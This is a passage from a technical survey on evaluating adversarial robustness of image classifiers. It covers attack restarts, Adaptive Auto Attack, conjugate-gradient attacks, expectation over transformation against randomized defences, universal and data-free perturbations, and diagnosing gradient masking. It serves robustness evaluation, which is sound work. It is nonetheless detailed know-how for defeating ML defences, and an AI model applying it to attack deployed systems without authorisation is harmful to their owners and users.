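| Each wrong class in turn | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 44.05 |
| Tuned PGD, output-diversified starts | 150 × 20 | 3,000 | 44.00 |

With output-diversified starts, 400 gradients were slightly more effective than 180,000 with random pixel starts. After tuning, 3,000 gradients were about as effective as 180,000 used on individual classes.

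The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is an exception. With 1.8 million gradients per image, tuned PGD from random starts lowered its accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for class-by-class targeting. Gowal and colleagues found that this network is far from linear around each image, so they think an attack needs many restarts to escape poor local maxima. Output-diversified starts lowered the accuracy further, to 88.13%, with a million gradients.

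Targeting every class is impractical on ImageNet, which has 999 wrong classes for each image, so Gowal and colleagues targeted only the highest-scoring ones. Two targets were enough to beat PGD with the same amount of computation on all three models they tested. Under PGD, a ResNet-152 with extra "denoising" blocks had seemed more robust than the standard version, but under the stronger, targeted attack the two were about equal.

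### Adaptive Auto Attack

Random output directions make no use of what earlier runs revealed about the model. In *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022) recorded the random class weights used in successful runs on 11 defended models and found consistent biases. On some models, successful starts tended, as expected, to lower the true class's logit and raise the logit of the class the model eventually chose, but on others they tended to raise the true class's logit. Liu, Cheng and colleagues suspect that gradient masking causes the unexpected pattern.

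Their attack, Adaptive Auto Attack, uses these biases to choose later starting points. The first restart uses random weights, and the attack adds up the weights from all the images on which it succeeds. In later restarts, it draws the true class's weight from between −0.5 and 0.1 if this sum is negative, or between −0.1 and 0.5 if it is positive. It gives one randomly chosen wrong class a weight of 0.8 or −0.8, again following the sign of the sum, and draws the remaining weights at random.

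Before each restart, the attack also discards the images that seem hardest to fool, which are those with the lowest margin loss. The discarded share starts at zero, rises by ten percentage points per restart to 90%, and then rises more slowly to 97%. The number of steps per run increases from 25 to 50. Choosing which images to discard by their loss relies on a pattern that Liu, Cheng and colleagues found on five models. Images that an attack fooled within 2,000 iterations tended to have a higher loss than the others well before the attack succeeded. If the attack discards a vulnerable image by mistake, the image counts as correctly classified, so the result is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy.

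The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, for five of the 35 CIFAR-10 models tested. PGD and output-diversified starts used four restarts of 25 attack steps. The last two columns give the average number of gradients per test image for AutoAttack and Adaptive Auto Attack (A³).

| Model | PGD | Output-diversified | AutoAttack | A³ | AutoAttack gradients | A³ gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
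| Large adversarially trained network (WRN-70-16) | 66.75 | 66.06 | 65.88 | 65.78 | 1,290 | 220 |
| TRADES | 54.02 | 53.31 | 53.08 | 53.01 | 1,040 | 178 |
| MMA | 47.78 | 42.42 | 41.51 | 41.27 | 860 | 166 |
| Feature Scatter | 54.63 | 42.91 | 36.62 | 36.31 | 820 | 544 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 66.72 | 49.35 | 36.45 | 36.21 | 850 | 552 |

Results on Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation contradict the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues. With nearly the same number of gradients, changing only the starting points lowered robust accuracy by 12 and 17 points on these models, compared with only 0.7 points on the first two models.

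Adaptive Auto Attack measured lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 47 CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, by 0.1 points on average, and used less than a fifth as many gradients on average. It also used about a tenth as many forward passes, partly because AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack. Adaptive Auto Attack has no gradient-free component, so it may miss adversarial examples on a model whose gradients are useless.

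Most of the improvement over PGD comes from diversifying the outputs. On Feature Scatter, with 500 iterations per image, PGD reduced accuracy to 52.98% and output-diversified starts reduced it to 38.56%. Adapting the directions lowered it further to 37.92%, and discarding hard images lowered it to 36.75%. On three more conventional defences, adapting the directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.15 points more than random output directions did.

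### Changing the path instead of the start

An attack can also reach different maxima from the same starting point if it takes a less direct path. Yamamura and colleagues do this with a conjugate-gradient attack, ACG, which keeps APGD's rule for step sizes but replaces the gradient gₖ with

sₖ = gₖ + βₖsₖ₋₁,

and moves along the sign of sₖ. The coefficient βₖ depends on how the gradient has just changed:

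βₖ = −(gₖ · yₖ)/(sₖ₋₁ · yₖ), where yₖ = gₖ₋₁ − gₖ.

Ordinary momentum always adds part of the previous move to the next one. In ACG, βₖ can be negative, which pushes the attack away from its previous direction. These negative values seem essential to ACG's advantage over APGD. On the MMA model, ACG succeeded on 55.77% of images with five restarts, but on 50.68% when Yamamura and colleagues set negative coefficients to zero. APGD succeeded on 49.67%.

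ACG's less direct path often leads it towards a different class. On CIFAR-10 models, the leading wrong class changed at least once during the run on 42.47% of images with ACG and 1.36% with APGD. On images where only ACG succeeded, the two attacks ended up moving towards different classes 96.14% of the time. This is strong evidence that APGD often fails because of the class it moves towards.

With five restarts each, ACG beat APGD on 63 of the 64 models. A single ACG run matched or beat five APGD runs on about three-quarters of the models. Most of the benefit comes early in the run. On the MMA model, using ACG only until the step size was first halved, and ordinary gradients after that, gave the same success rate as using ACG throughout.

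Yamamura and colleagues also compared five 100-step ACG runs with a single 500-step run. Of the 42 CIFAR-10 models, each option did better on 20, and they tied on the other two. Restarts did better on 19 of the 22 CIFAR-100 and ImageNet models, but by at most 0.18 points. An attack that already explores widely therefore loses little from one long run instead of several short ones.

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, change the loss during the early steps. Their guided attack maximises

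p_m − p_y + λ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖₂²,

where p(x) and p(x′) are the vectors of class probabilities for the original and altered images. The extra term rewards any change in the probabilities. Its gradient weights each class by how much that class's probability has already changed, so if "truck" has risen by 0.10 and "cat" by 0.02, the attack pushes truck five times as hard as cat, other things being equal. The factor λ falls steadily to zero, which leaves only the ordinary probability margin.

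On all ten CIFAR-10 defences tested in 2020, one 100-step guided run lowered robust accuracy more than five restarts of APGD with the DLR loss. On a TRADES network, for example, robust accuracy was 53.29% after one guided run and 54.04% after five APGD runs. The two attacks differ in both the main loss and the extra term, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra term alone. Four more guided runs lowered robust accuracy by only 0.12 to 0.35 percentage points across the ten defences.

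### Dividing a fixed number of gradients

Suppose the evaluator can compute 1,000 gradients for one image, and a 100-step run succeeds with probability 5%. Ten such runs succeed at least once with probability 40%. Fifty runs of 20 steps would do equally well if each succeeded with probability 1%, and a single run of 1,000 steps would need a success probability of 40%. When these probabilities are small, making each run a fifth as long and doing five times as many raises the overall chance of success if each run's chance falls by less than a factor of five.

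The evaluator usually doesn't know these probabilities, but very short runs may not cover the budget, and long runs with a fixed step size may cycle. Doldo and colleagues (2025) detect exact cycles by storing a hash, or short fingerprint, of each perturbation. Stopping at the first repeat saved up to 96% of the gradient computations on some models, and the evaluator can use these for a new start. They also found that some images need thousands of iterations before the model makes an error, so cutting every run short would miss a few adversarial examples.

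Gowal and colleagues recommend tuning the loss, optimiser and step size with a single run, then adding as many restarts as the budget allows. Results from Sriramanan and colleagues suggest that those restarts should have different targets. With 500 gradients, guided runs against the five leading wrong classes beat five untargeted guided runs on all ten defences, by 0.08 to 0.40 points.

On a ten-class problem, a sensible way to use 1,000 gradients is therefore one untargeted run of 100 steps, followed by 100 steps against each of the nine wrong classes. AutoAttack's two versions of APGD divide their gradients this way. The evaluator should drop each image as soon as an attack succeeds on it. If the first run fools the model on 4,500 of 10,000 images, only the other 5,500 need the nine targeted runs. The total is at most 5.95 million gradients instead of 10 million. The gradients saved are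 enough for seven more 100-step runs on each remaining image, and these runs could use output-diversified starts.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use restarts, but mainly to check results from attacks that need less computation. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares image models that use standard attention, a mechanism for combining information from different parts of an image, with models that use a variant called differential attention. Running PGD from three random starts raised the attack's success rate on all the datasets, but the models with differential attention remained at least as vulnerable as the standard ones. The rise is hard to interpret because the original figures were averages over several runs, and counting an image as a success if any of three runs succeeds can't give a lower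 rate than the average of those runs.

*Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) ranked 20 encoders, networks that turn inputs into lists of features, by a measure based on the strongest perturbation that ten-step PGD found. The rankings with one restart and five restarts had a rank correlation above 0.97, where 1 means the same order, so one restart was enough to compare these encoders. But one restart may still measure each model's robustness inaccurately, because extra restarts could lower every score without changing the order.

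Small differences matter more when the result is a headline robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) shortened the attacks in its version of AutoAttack from 100 steps to 40, on the grounds that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early, and left out FAB. Its robust accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than those on RobustBench. This difference is larger than the gain from running APGD five times instead of once on most of the models that Yamamura and colleagues tested, so an evaluator who has shortened the attacks or used fewer types should probably undo those cuts before adding random restarts.

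## Using gradients from random draws and other inputs

The attacks described so far compute every gradient at the image under attack, on a model that always gives the same output for the same image. If the model is random, two gradients at the same image can point in very different directions, and the evaluator has to average several to get a reliable estimate. An evaluator can also combine gradients from many images to look for a single perturbation that fools the model on most images, including those whose gradients the evaluator never computed.

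### Averaging draws at one input

Some defences make a classifier random by adding noise to the image, cropping or blurring it at random, or changing the output. The evaluator then wants an input that fools the classifier on average over these random choices. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, use the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The attack, called expectation over transformation (EOT), makes m random draws at each step and follows the mean of their gradients.

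The number of draws needed depends on how noisy the gradients are. Write μ for the true mean gradient and v for the total variance, which is the average squared distance between a single gradient and μ. The errors of the draws average to zero, so the dot product of the m-draw mean with μ is ‖μ‖² on average. Averaging m independent draws divides the variance by m, so the squared length of their mean is about ‖μ‖² + v/m. The cosine between the m-draw mean and μ is therefore about

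‖μ‖ / √(‖μ‖² + v/m).

The table uses ‖μ‖ = 1 and v = 99, which makes a single gradient about ten times as long as the mean gradient. The last column compares the first-order gain of a sign step along the averaged gradient with the gain of a sign step along μ. This comparison assumes Gaussian noise and mean derivatives of the same size at every pixel.

| Draws | Cosine with μ | Share of the exact sign step's gain |
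|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 25% |
| 50 | 0.58 | 52% |
| 100 | 0.71 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | over 99% |

Reaching a cosine of 0.9 would take about 420 draws. Even with 100 draws per step, an attack of 100 steps computes 10,000 gradients for one image, about ten times as many as the two APGD attacks in AutoAttack combined.

Short steps reduce the need to average several draws per step, because the attack also averages across steps. Suppose the mean gradient hardly changes during 100 short sign steps, each based on a single draw. If each pixel moves in the right direction on 54% of steps, it has a 79% chance of a net move in that direction after 100 steps. A single sign step based on the average of 100 draws moves it the right way 84% of the time. Steps of 2ε lose this benefit, because each one overrides the steps before it.

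### Noise added to the output

*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019) proposed adding Gaussian noise to the class probabilities a model returns. The defence targets attackers who see only these outputs and estimate each derivative by dividing the difference between the outputs at two nearby inputs by 2h, the distance between the inputs. *Output Randomization* (Park, Khan and colleagues, 2021) set h to 0.0001, so the division multiplies the noise by 5,000.

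A white-box attacker differentiates the model directly. The added noise doesn't depend on the input, so it doesn't change the derivative of any probability. It can disturb the attack only by changing how much weight the loss gives to each class.

Both papers tested the defence against a white-box Carlini–Wagner attack with an ℓ2 penalty. When the attack ignored the noise, the defence was still ineffective at low noise levels but had some success at higher ones. When the attack averaged over 10, 50 or 100 samples, it overcame the defence, and a small number was enough. Averaging is easy here because the randomness enters only after the last layer.

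In 2021, Park and colleagues also tried a version that adds noise to the logits during training but not during testing. With noise of standard deviation 100, a wide ResNet had 88.07% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with cross-entropy but 0.0% under PGD with a margin loss. Averaging gradients over random draws can't help against this model because the model isn't random when the attack runs. Park and colleagues suspect the cross-entropy attack was stuck in a local maximum. Overconfidence is another plausible explanation. The model needs very large gaps between logits to withstand such noise, and gaps that large may make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero.

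### Random image transformations

Averaging is harder when the randomness comes before the network. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), a defence from 2019, applies a random sequence of blurs, crops, colour changes and other transformations to each image. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner built a similar defence from differentiable transformations and tuned it for robustness. They attacked it with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives the defence's accuracy in per cent.

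| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.12 | 89.04 |
| Standard EOT attack | 33.83 | 70.79 |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.13 | 85.46 |
| New attack by Sitawarin and colleagues | 29.91 | 6.34 |

On Imagenette, relying on standard averaging would have overstated robust accuracy by at least 64 points. The new attack also averages over draws, but it uses a different loss and optimiser. Sitawarin and colleagues explain its success in terms of the variance of the gradients. This explanation fits the cosine formula, in which halving v has the same effect as doubling the number of draws.

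AutoAttack did worse than the standard EOT attack on both datasets. One likely reason is that APGD halves its step based on comparisons of loss values, which are noisy here. A lucky draw can make a point look like the best so far, and later steps then appear to make no progress.

If the evaluator approximates the model's gradients badly, averaging them over more random draws reduces the noise but still gives the wrong direction. The original evaluation of BaRT trained small networks to imitate each transformation and computed gradients through those networks. Sitawarin and colleagues repeated this in 2022 on a version of BaRT with only differentiable transformations, using EOT in every attack. Robust accuracy was 65.28% with the imitation networks and 26.06% with exact gradients. It was 41.25% when the attack treated each transformation as leaving the image unchanged, so using the imitation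 networks made the attack weaker than ignoring the transformations did. The networks could move information only about ten pixels, too short a distance to reproduce a crop.

The evaluator also needs enough draws to decide whether the attack has succeeded. *Stochastic Security* (2020) reports that evaluations of random classifiers typically used 10 to 30 draws. Its defence runs each image through a long random process before classifying it, and it needed about 150 draws to make predictions stable enough for several hundred attack steps.

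Suppose a random model decides by majority vote and each draw has a 45% chance of being wrong on some image. With enough draws the model is right, but a vote of 20 draws gives the wrong label about 25% of the time, and a vote of 150 draws about 9% of the time. An attack that checks for success at every step will soon record an error that isn't real. The evaluator should test the final image again with many fresh draws.

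### Gradients at unrelated inputs in a random network

Gradients at different inputs also have a mean, and the same kind of calculation gives its usefulness for the random two-layer network f. With k hidden units, activation ψ, random weights wᵢ and random signs aᵢ, the network's gradient at x is

∇f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aᵢψ′(wᵢ · x)wᵢ.

Take two independent random inputs, x and x′. In high dimensions they are almost perpendicular, so wᵢ · x and wᵢ · x′ behave like independent standard Gaussian variables. In the dot product of the two gradients, as in the calculation of the gradient's length, only the terms that pair a hidden unit with itself survive. Their sum is close to (E ψ′)², where E ψ′ is the average slope of the activation over a standard Gaussian input. Each gradient has a squared length of about E[ψ′²], so

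cos(∇f(x), ∇f(x′)) ≈ (E ψ′)² / E[ψ′²].

A ReLU has slope 1 for half of all inputs and 0 for the other half. Each gradient therefore uses half of the hidden units, and the gradients at two unrelated inputs have half of those in common, so their cosine is (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2. With 3,072 input dimensions, the terms that don't quite cancel change this by only about 0.02. If the inputs are at an angle θ instead of a right angle, the cosine is 1 − θ/π, so inputs 60° apart have gradients with a cosine of 2/3.

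The quadratic activation ψ(z) = z² has slope 2z, which averages to zero, so the cosine between gradients at unrelated inputs is zero. A gradient from one input therefore doesn't help attack an unrelated one, but Montanari and Wu's theorem still guarantees that a step along an input's own gradient works.

Averaging the gradients at n random inputs strengthens the part they share. For the ReLU, the cosine between this average and the gradient at a new input is about 0.71/√(1 + 1/n), which gives 0.50 for one gradient, 0.67 for ten and 0.70 for a hundred. Unlike the cosine for a random model, it does not approach 1 as n grows, because each input's gradient also has a part that can't be recovered by averaging gradients at other inputs. With the quadratic activation, the gradients have no shared part, so the cosine is zero for any n.

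As n grows, the ReLU average approaches the direction Σ aᵢwᵢ, which doesn't depend on the input. Bubeck and colleagues point out that their ReLU theorem also holds for a step in this direction, so on the random model, the same direction can be used for every input in place of its own gradient.

A step along the shared direction has to be 1.41 times as long as a gradient step to have the same effect, because a step of length s changes the score by 0.50s along the shared direction and by about 0.71s along the gradient. Steps along the shared direction flip 84% of predictions at length 2 and 97% at length 3, compared with 95% and 99.7% for gradient steps.

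These figures assume that the attacker knows the current prediction and steps in the direction that opposes it. A fixed perturbation that lowers every score can flip only the positive predictions, which halves the success rate to about 42% at length 2. All these numbers are calculations for random weights, so experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks have useful shared directions.

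### Shared directions in trained networks

A universal perturbation is a single change that causes errors on many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found such perturbations for six ImageNet networks and traced them to directions that many images share (*Universal adversarial perturbations*, 2016).

They first found, for each image, the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary. This change is perpendicular to the boundary, so its direction is the most efficient one for changing the prediction with a small step near that image. They scaled each change to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. A singular value decomposition of this matrix finds the direction u that maximizes the sum of squared cosines between u and the columns, then the direction perpendicular to u that maximizes the same sum, and so on.

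Because the cosines are squared, a singular vector can capture a direction that an average would miss. If half the columns point along u and the other half along −u, their average is zero, but u is still the top singular vector. An attacker can then try both signs on each image, which takes two predictions and no gradients.

For CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, the singular values fell quickly, whereas those of a matrix of random directions fell slowly. Most of the boundary directions therefore lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image. In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by drawing a random vector from the subspace spanned by the top 100 singular vectors and scaling it to about 4% of the length of a typical image. Adding this vector changed the prediction on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random vector of the same length drawn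 from the whole image space.

The restriction helps so much because it makes random vectors align better with the boundary direction. Suppose half the squared length of a typical boundary direction lies in the 100-dimensional subspace. A random vector from that subspace then has a typical cosine of √(0.5/100), or about 0.07, with the boundary direction. For an unrestricted random vector in about 150,000 dimensions, the typical cosine is 0.0026, which is 27 times smaller.

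Building the vector from a set of images works far better than drawing it at random from the subspace. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues go through the images one at a time, and whenever the current perturbation fails on an image, they add the smallest further change that takes the image to the decision boundary and project the total back into the budget. At the same 4% length, this perturbation changed 85% of CaffeNet's predictions. They estimate that if the boundaries near different images were unrelated, a universal perturbation would need to be at least ten times as long.

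These percentages are fooling rates, the share of images whose predicted label changes. A fooling rate can't be converted directly into robust accuracy because it also counts images the model misclassified before the attack.

### Singular vectors from a few dozen images

In their main experiments, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 images to build each perturbation. With 500 images, they changed just over 30% of GoogLeNet's predictions. In *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017) needed far fewer images because they worked with a hidden layer of the network instead of the decision boundary.

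The Jacobian J(x) of the layer at an image x is the table of derivatives of each activation with respect to each pixel. A small perturbation δ changes the activations by about J(x)δ. Khrulkov and Oseledets look for the δ within an ℓ∞ budget that maximizes the sum of the tenth powers of the entries of J(x)δ over a batch of images.

They stack the Jacobians of all the images into one matrix A, which would take roughly 30 terabytes to store. Automatic differentiation can multiply A by a vector without storing it, and their method needs nothing more. Each iteration has four steps:

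1. Multiply the current perturbation by A to get the change in every activation.
2. Raise each change to the ninth power, which keeps its sign and emphasises the largest changes.
3. Multiply the result by the transpose of A, which gives a gradient with respect to the pixels.
4. Replace each entry by its sign.

The last step is the best response under an ℓ∞ budget, applied to a gradient summed over many images. About 60 iterations gave good accuracy. On 64 images, 60 iterations require 3,840 pairs of products, compared with a million gradients for 100 steps of PGD on 10,000 images.

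On 50,000 images, with a budget of 10/255 and the best layer for each network, the 2017 perturbations changed 60% of predictions on VGG-19, 52% on VGG-16 and 44% on ResNet-50. Perturbations computed from 16 images instead of 64 still changed 56% on VGG-19. Larger batches hardly helped, so a few images are enough to find what the Jacobians have in common.

The choice of layer mattered more than the number of images. On VGG-19, reported rates ranged from 33% to 60% across layers, and layers nearer the input tended to work better. Khrulkov and Oseledets don't use the labels or the final scores, so their perturbation disturbs the hidden layer as much as possible, whether or not this causes an error. That probably explains why the 2016 algorithm, with 10,000 images and the same budget, reached 78% on both VGG networks.

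### How much of the gradient a subspace captures

Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, relate the fooling rate of a subspace to how much of the gradient it contains. They consider a two-class model with score f and an attacker who can choose any perturbation in the subspace for each input. The subspace is viable with parameters α and δ if the gradient, scaled to length 1, has a projection onto the subspace of length at least α for all but a share δ of inputs.

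Their bound compares ε with the margin f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖, which is the first-order distance from x to the decision boundary. Suppose the gradient is L-Lipschitz and has length at least β on all but a share γ of inputs. For ℓ2 budgets up to αβ/L, the fooling rate is then at least

(share of inputs with margin at most αε/2) − δ − γ.

So if the subspace contains at least half the length of nearly every gradient, a perturbation of length ε changes the model's prediction on nearly every input whose margin is at most ε/4. This bound is conservative, since on a linear model the attack would succeed on every input whose margin is at most ε/2.

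The value of α depends on how the attacker chooses the subspace. A random subspace of k dimensions contains about √(k/d) of the gradient's length, which is 10% when k is 1% of d. A subspace spanned by the first k eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the scaled gradients can contain much more. If the first k eigenvalues add up to s, this subspace is viable for any α below √s, with δ = (1 − s)/(1 − α²). For example, if s = 0.9, at least 87% of inputs have at least half of their gradient's length in the subspace.

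A covariance matrix has one drawback for finding a shared direction: computing it subtracts the mean gradient. On a linear classifier, every gradient is the same, so the covariance is zero and its eigenvectors don't identify the one direction that works on every input. An evaluator looking for a shared direction should stack the gradients without subtracting the mean, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did with their boundary directions.

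Dohmatob and colleagues tested the theory in 2022 on small networks, including one trained to tell handwritten zeros from eights. They computed gradients at 1,000 examples and used the top eigenvector as a universal perturbation for separate test data. The largest eigenvalue was much larger than the rest. The fooling rate rose quickly with the perturbation budget and stayed above the theoretical bound.

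They also prove that if the inputs of one class are spread uniformly over a ball, a small step in any direction moves most of them outside the ball, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. With 150,000 dimensions and a step of 4% of the radius, the theorem gives a fooling rate of practically 100%. Random vectors of about that relative length fooled CaffeNet on only 10% of images, so the assumption describes natural images poorly.

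### Attacks confined to random subspaces

An attacker may be able to change only some of the inputs, such as the readings from one of several sensors. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured how much this restriction weakens PGD. In most of their experiments, they chose k of the d pixel values at random for each image and let the attack change only those.

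A linear model predicts the result. Suppose an attacker can change only k of the d pixel values. Under ℓ∞, a sign step gains ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives at those k values, which is on average k/d of the total. Under ℓ2, the gain is ε times the length of the gradient restricted to those values, which is about √(k/d) of the full gradient's length. An attacker limited to a quarter of the pixel values therefore needs four times the usual ℓ∞ budget but only twice the usual ℓ2 budget to achieve the same gain.

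Experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks matched these predictions closely. When Godfrey and colleagues plotted the success rate against ε · k/d for ℓ∞ attacks, or ε√(k/d) for ℓ2 attacks, the curves for different values of k almost coincided. On a ResNet-50, success fell sharply only when the attack could change less than about 10% of the pixel values. That threshold probably depends on the model. Perturbations much smaller than the allowed size often fool an undefended network, so an attack can lose most of its first-order gain and still succeed, but it can lose less against a robust model.

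The agreement with a linear model also supports the view that these networks are close enough to linear for gradient steps to work. But subspace attacks still compute a gradient at every image and then discard part of it, so they don't save the evaluator any gradient computations.

### Perturbations made without real images

Some methods compute universal perturbations without real images. They start from noise and look for a perturbation that produces very large activations throughout the network, on the theory that this will disrupt the processing of any image. Fast Feature Fool (2017), the first of these methods, changed 47% of VGG-16's predictions.

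In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) improved on this by taking training inputs from the perturbation itself. They noticed that a network assigns different classes to different regions of a universal perturbation, as it would with a real photograph. Their method, PSP-UAP, adds noise to the current perturbation, cuts out random regions and enlarges them to full size. It then rotates, rescales or shuffles these crops and uses them as the images to attack. The loss gives more weight to crops on which the perturbation has little effect.

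The table compares fooling rates, in per cent, for four ImageNet networks with ordinary training. All the attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255 and full access to the network. SGA-UAP is a 2023 method that uses ImageNet images.

| Network | 2016 algorithm, 10,000 images | Singular vectors, 64 images | SGA-UAP, real images | PSP-UAP, no real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 78.3 | 52 | 98.36 | 96.26 |
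| VGG-19 | 77.8 | 60 | 97.69 | 94.65 |
| GoogLeNet | 78.9 | – | 92.12 | 81.43 |
| ResNet-152 | 84.0 | – | 94.04 | 85.65 |

PSP-UAP does better without images than the 2016 algorithm did with 10,000. Its average fooling rate, including AlexNet, is 89.95%, about six points below SGA-UAP's. Working without real data lowers the fooling rate by only two or three points on the VGG networks but by more than eight on the other two.

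"Data-free" is slightly too strong, because Lee and colleagues chose the method's settings using ImageNet training images, and the network's weights also contain a great deal of information about its training images. Real images from another source may work just as well. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) found in *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* that perturbations built from Microsoft COCO, a separate collection of photographs, were about as effective against ImageNet networks as those built from ImageNet.

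Perturbations made without real images can also transfer better between networks. PSP-UAP perturbations computed on ResNet-152 changed 77.7% of predictions on average on the four other networks that Lee and colleagues tested. SGA-UAP perturbations changed 69.1%, although they were stronger on ResNet-152 itself.

### When a shared direction can replace the input's own gradient

On an undefended image classifier, a good universal perturbation can change 80% to 98% of predictions when used in place of the gradient at a new image. Methods that optimise the perturbation over many real or synthetic images achieve the highest rates. A top singular vector takes less work to compute but changes only about half the predictions, and a random vector from the leading 100 directions changes just over a third. An unrestricted random direction does not work as a replacement for the gradient.

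Reusing a universal perturbation saves less computation than it appears to, because undefended networks are also easy to attack one image at a time, often in a few PGD steps. The perturbation is more useful to an attacker who can't compute a gradient for each new image than to an evaluator who can.

Evaluators most need to save computation on robust models, but shared directions are weaker against them. Weng and colleagues found in 2023 that networks adversarially trained under ℓ∞ withstood various types of universal perturbations better than other networks. A universal perturbation has to work on every image, so it can't exploit the weaknesses that remain near a particular image.

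More recently, and on a different task, *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) also found that a single universal perturbation was less effective than perturbations optimised for each image. It attacked a detector of AI-generated images with perturbations confined to a band at the top or bottom of the picture. The universal perturbation made the detector accept about 35% of the generated images as real.

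An evaluator who already has a universal perturbation can try it on every test image before running PGD. This takes one prediction per image and leaves fewer images to attack. The remaining images need their own gradients, and if the model is randomized, the evaluator has to average each gradient over enough draws to get a reliable direction.

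## Checking whether a failed attack means a robust model

When every run fails on an image, either the budget contains no adversarial example or it contains one that the gradients don't lead to. The second case is called gradient masking, and it can come from a defence's design or from training. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the limits the defenders had set for an attacker. They name three ways a design can cause masking, each requiring a different change to the attack.

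### Shattered, random and vanishing gradients

A gradient is shattered when a non-differentiable operation or numerical error makes it undefined or wrong. One of the nine defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

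An evaluator can spot a zero gradient in the attack's record because the image never changes and the loss stays flat from the first step. A wrong gradient is harder to spot because the image still changes. To check for one, the evaluator can take a very short sign step of size α and compare the rise in the loss with the predicted rise, α‖g‖₁. If the two disagree however short the step is, within the limits of rounding, the gradient is wrong.

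If the cross-entropy gradient has rounded to zero, the attack may need a different loss, but changing the loss won't help if a layer has no useful derivative. In that case, Athalye and colleagues run the network normally to compute its output, but replace the layer with a similar, differentiable function when computing the gradient. If the layer barely changes the image, as with JPEG compression, the replacement can be the identity function, which has a derivative of 1. When they also used the replacement to compute the output, the attack was much weaker or completely ineffective on the defences where they tried it.

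On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, a network with thermometer encoding and no adversarial training had 50% accuracy under an attack by the defence's designers and 0% under an attack that used the repaired gradient. With adversarial training added, accuracy was 80% under the first attack and 30% under the second. The same kind of training without the encoding gave 47%, so the encoding had made the network less robust.

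Random gradients come from defences that change the image or the network at random, so the gradient and the loss vary each time they are computed on the same image. The evaluator should reconsider how many random draws the attack averages at each step. One of the nine defences resizes and pads each image at random. Its designers attacked it using a fixed set of resizing patterns, which left 32.8% accuracy, and called an attack over many more patterns "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at each step and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten.

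Vanishing and exploding gradients usually come from a defence that runs a network many times in a loop, because the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the passes. Over 100 passes, a gradient that shrinks by 10% per pass ends at about 0.003% of its original length, and one that grows by 10% per pass ends almost 14,000 times longer. The recorded gradients are then extremely small or large, or contain values that have rounded to zero or overflowed.

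An evaluator using raw gradient steps should first switch to sign steps or normalised steps, which ignore the gradient's overall length. That isn't enough if the gradient's values have already rounded to zero or overflowed. PixelDefend, for example, cleans each image with a generative model before classifying it, and its designers reported 46% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues replaced the derivative of the cleaning loop with an approximation, which reduced accuracy to 9%. An attacker can also search only among images that the loop leaves unchanged, by writing the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and produces only such images, and optimising z.

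Training can also cause gradient masking without any of these faults. The gradient is exact, repeatable and of ordinary size, but following it still doesn't lead to nearby inputs that the model misclassifies. Catastrophic overfitting is one example, and two recent studies describe others.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains image classifiers by trial and reward. For each training image, the network samples a class, half the time from its own predicted probabilities and half the time from all classes equally. If the class is correct, training makes it more probable. If it is wrong, the network doesn't change, whereas ordinary training uses the correct label every time.

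In one experiment, 250 steps of PGD with a step size of 0.3 and an ℓ2 budget of 7.0 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary six-layer CIFAR-10 network from 90.74% to 5.00%. The same attack reduced the accuracy of a six-layer network trained by reinforcement learning from 88.50% to 55.77%.

During the attack, the cosine between successive gradients stayed near 0.8 on the ordinary network but fell to about −0.2 on the other. The gradients were also about a sixth as long. The shorter gradients don't slow a normalised attack, but the reversals do. Zou and colleagues write the squared distance from the starting image as

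Σ ℓₜ² + 2 Σ ℓᵢℓⱼ cos(uᵢ, uⱼ),

where ℓₜ is the length of step t, uₜ is its direction, and the second sum covers every pair of steps.

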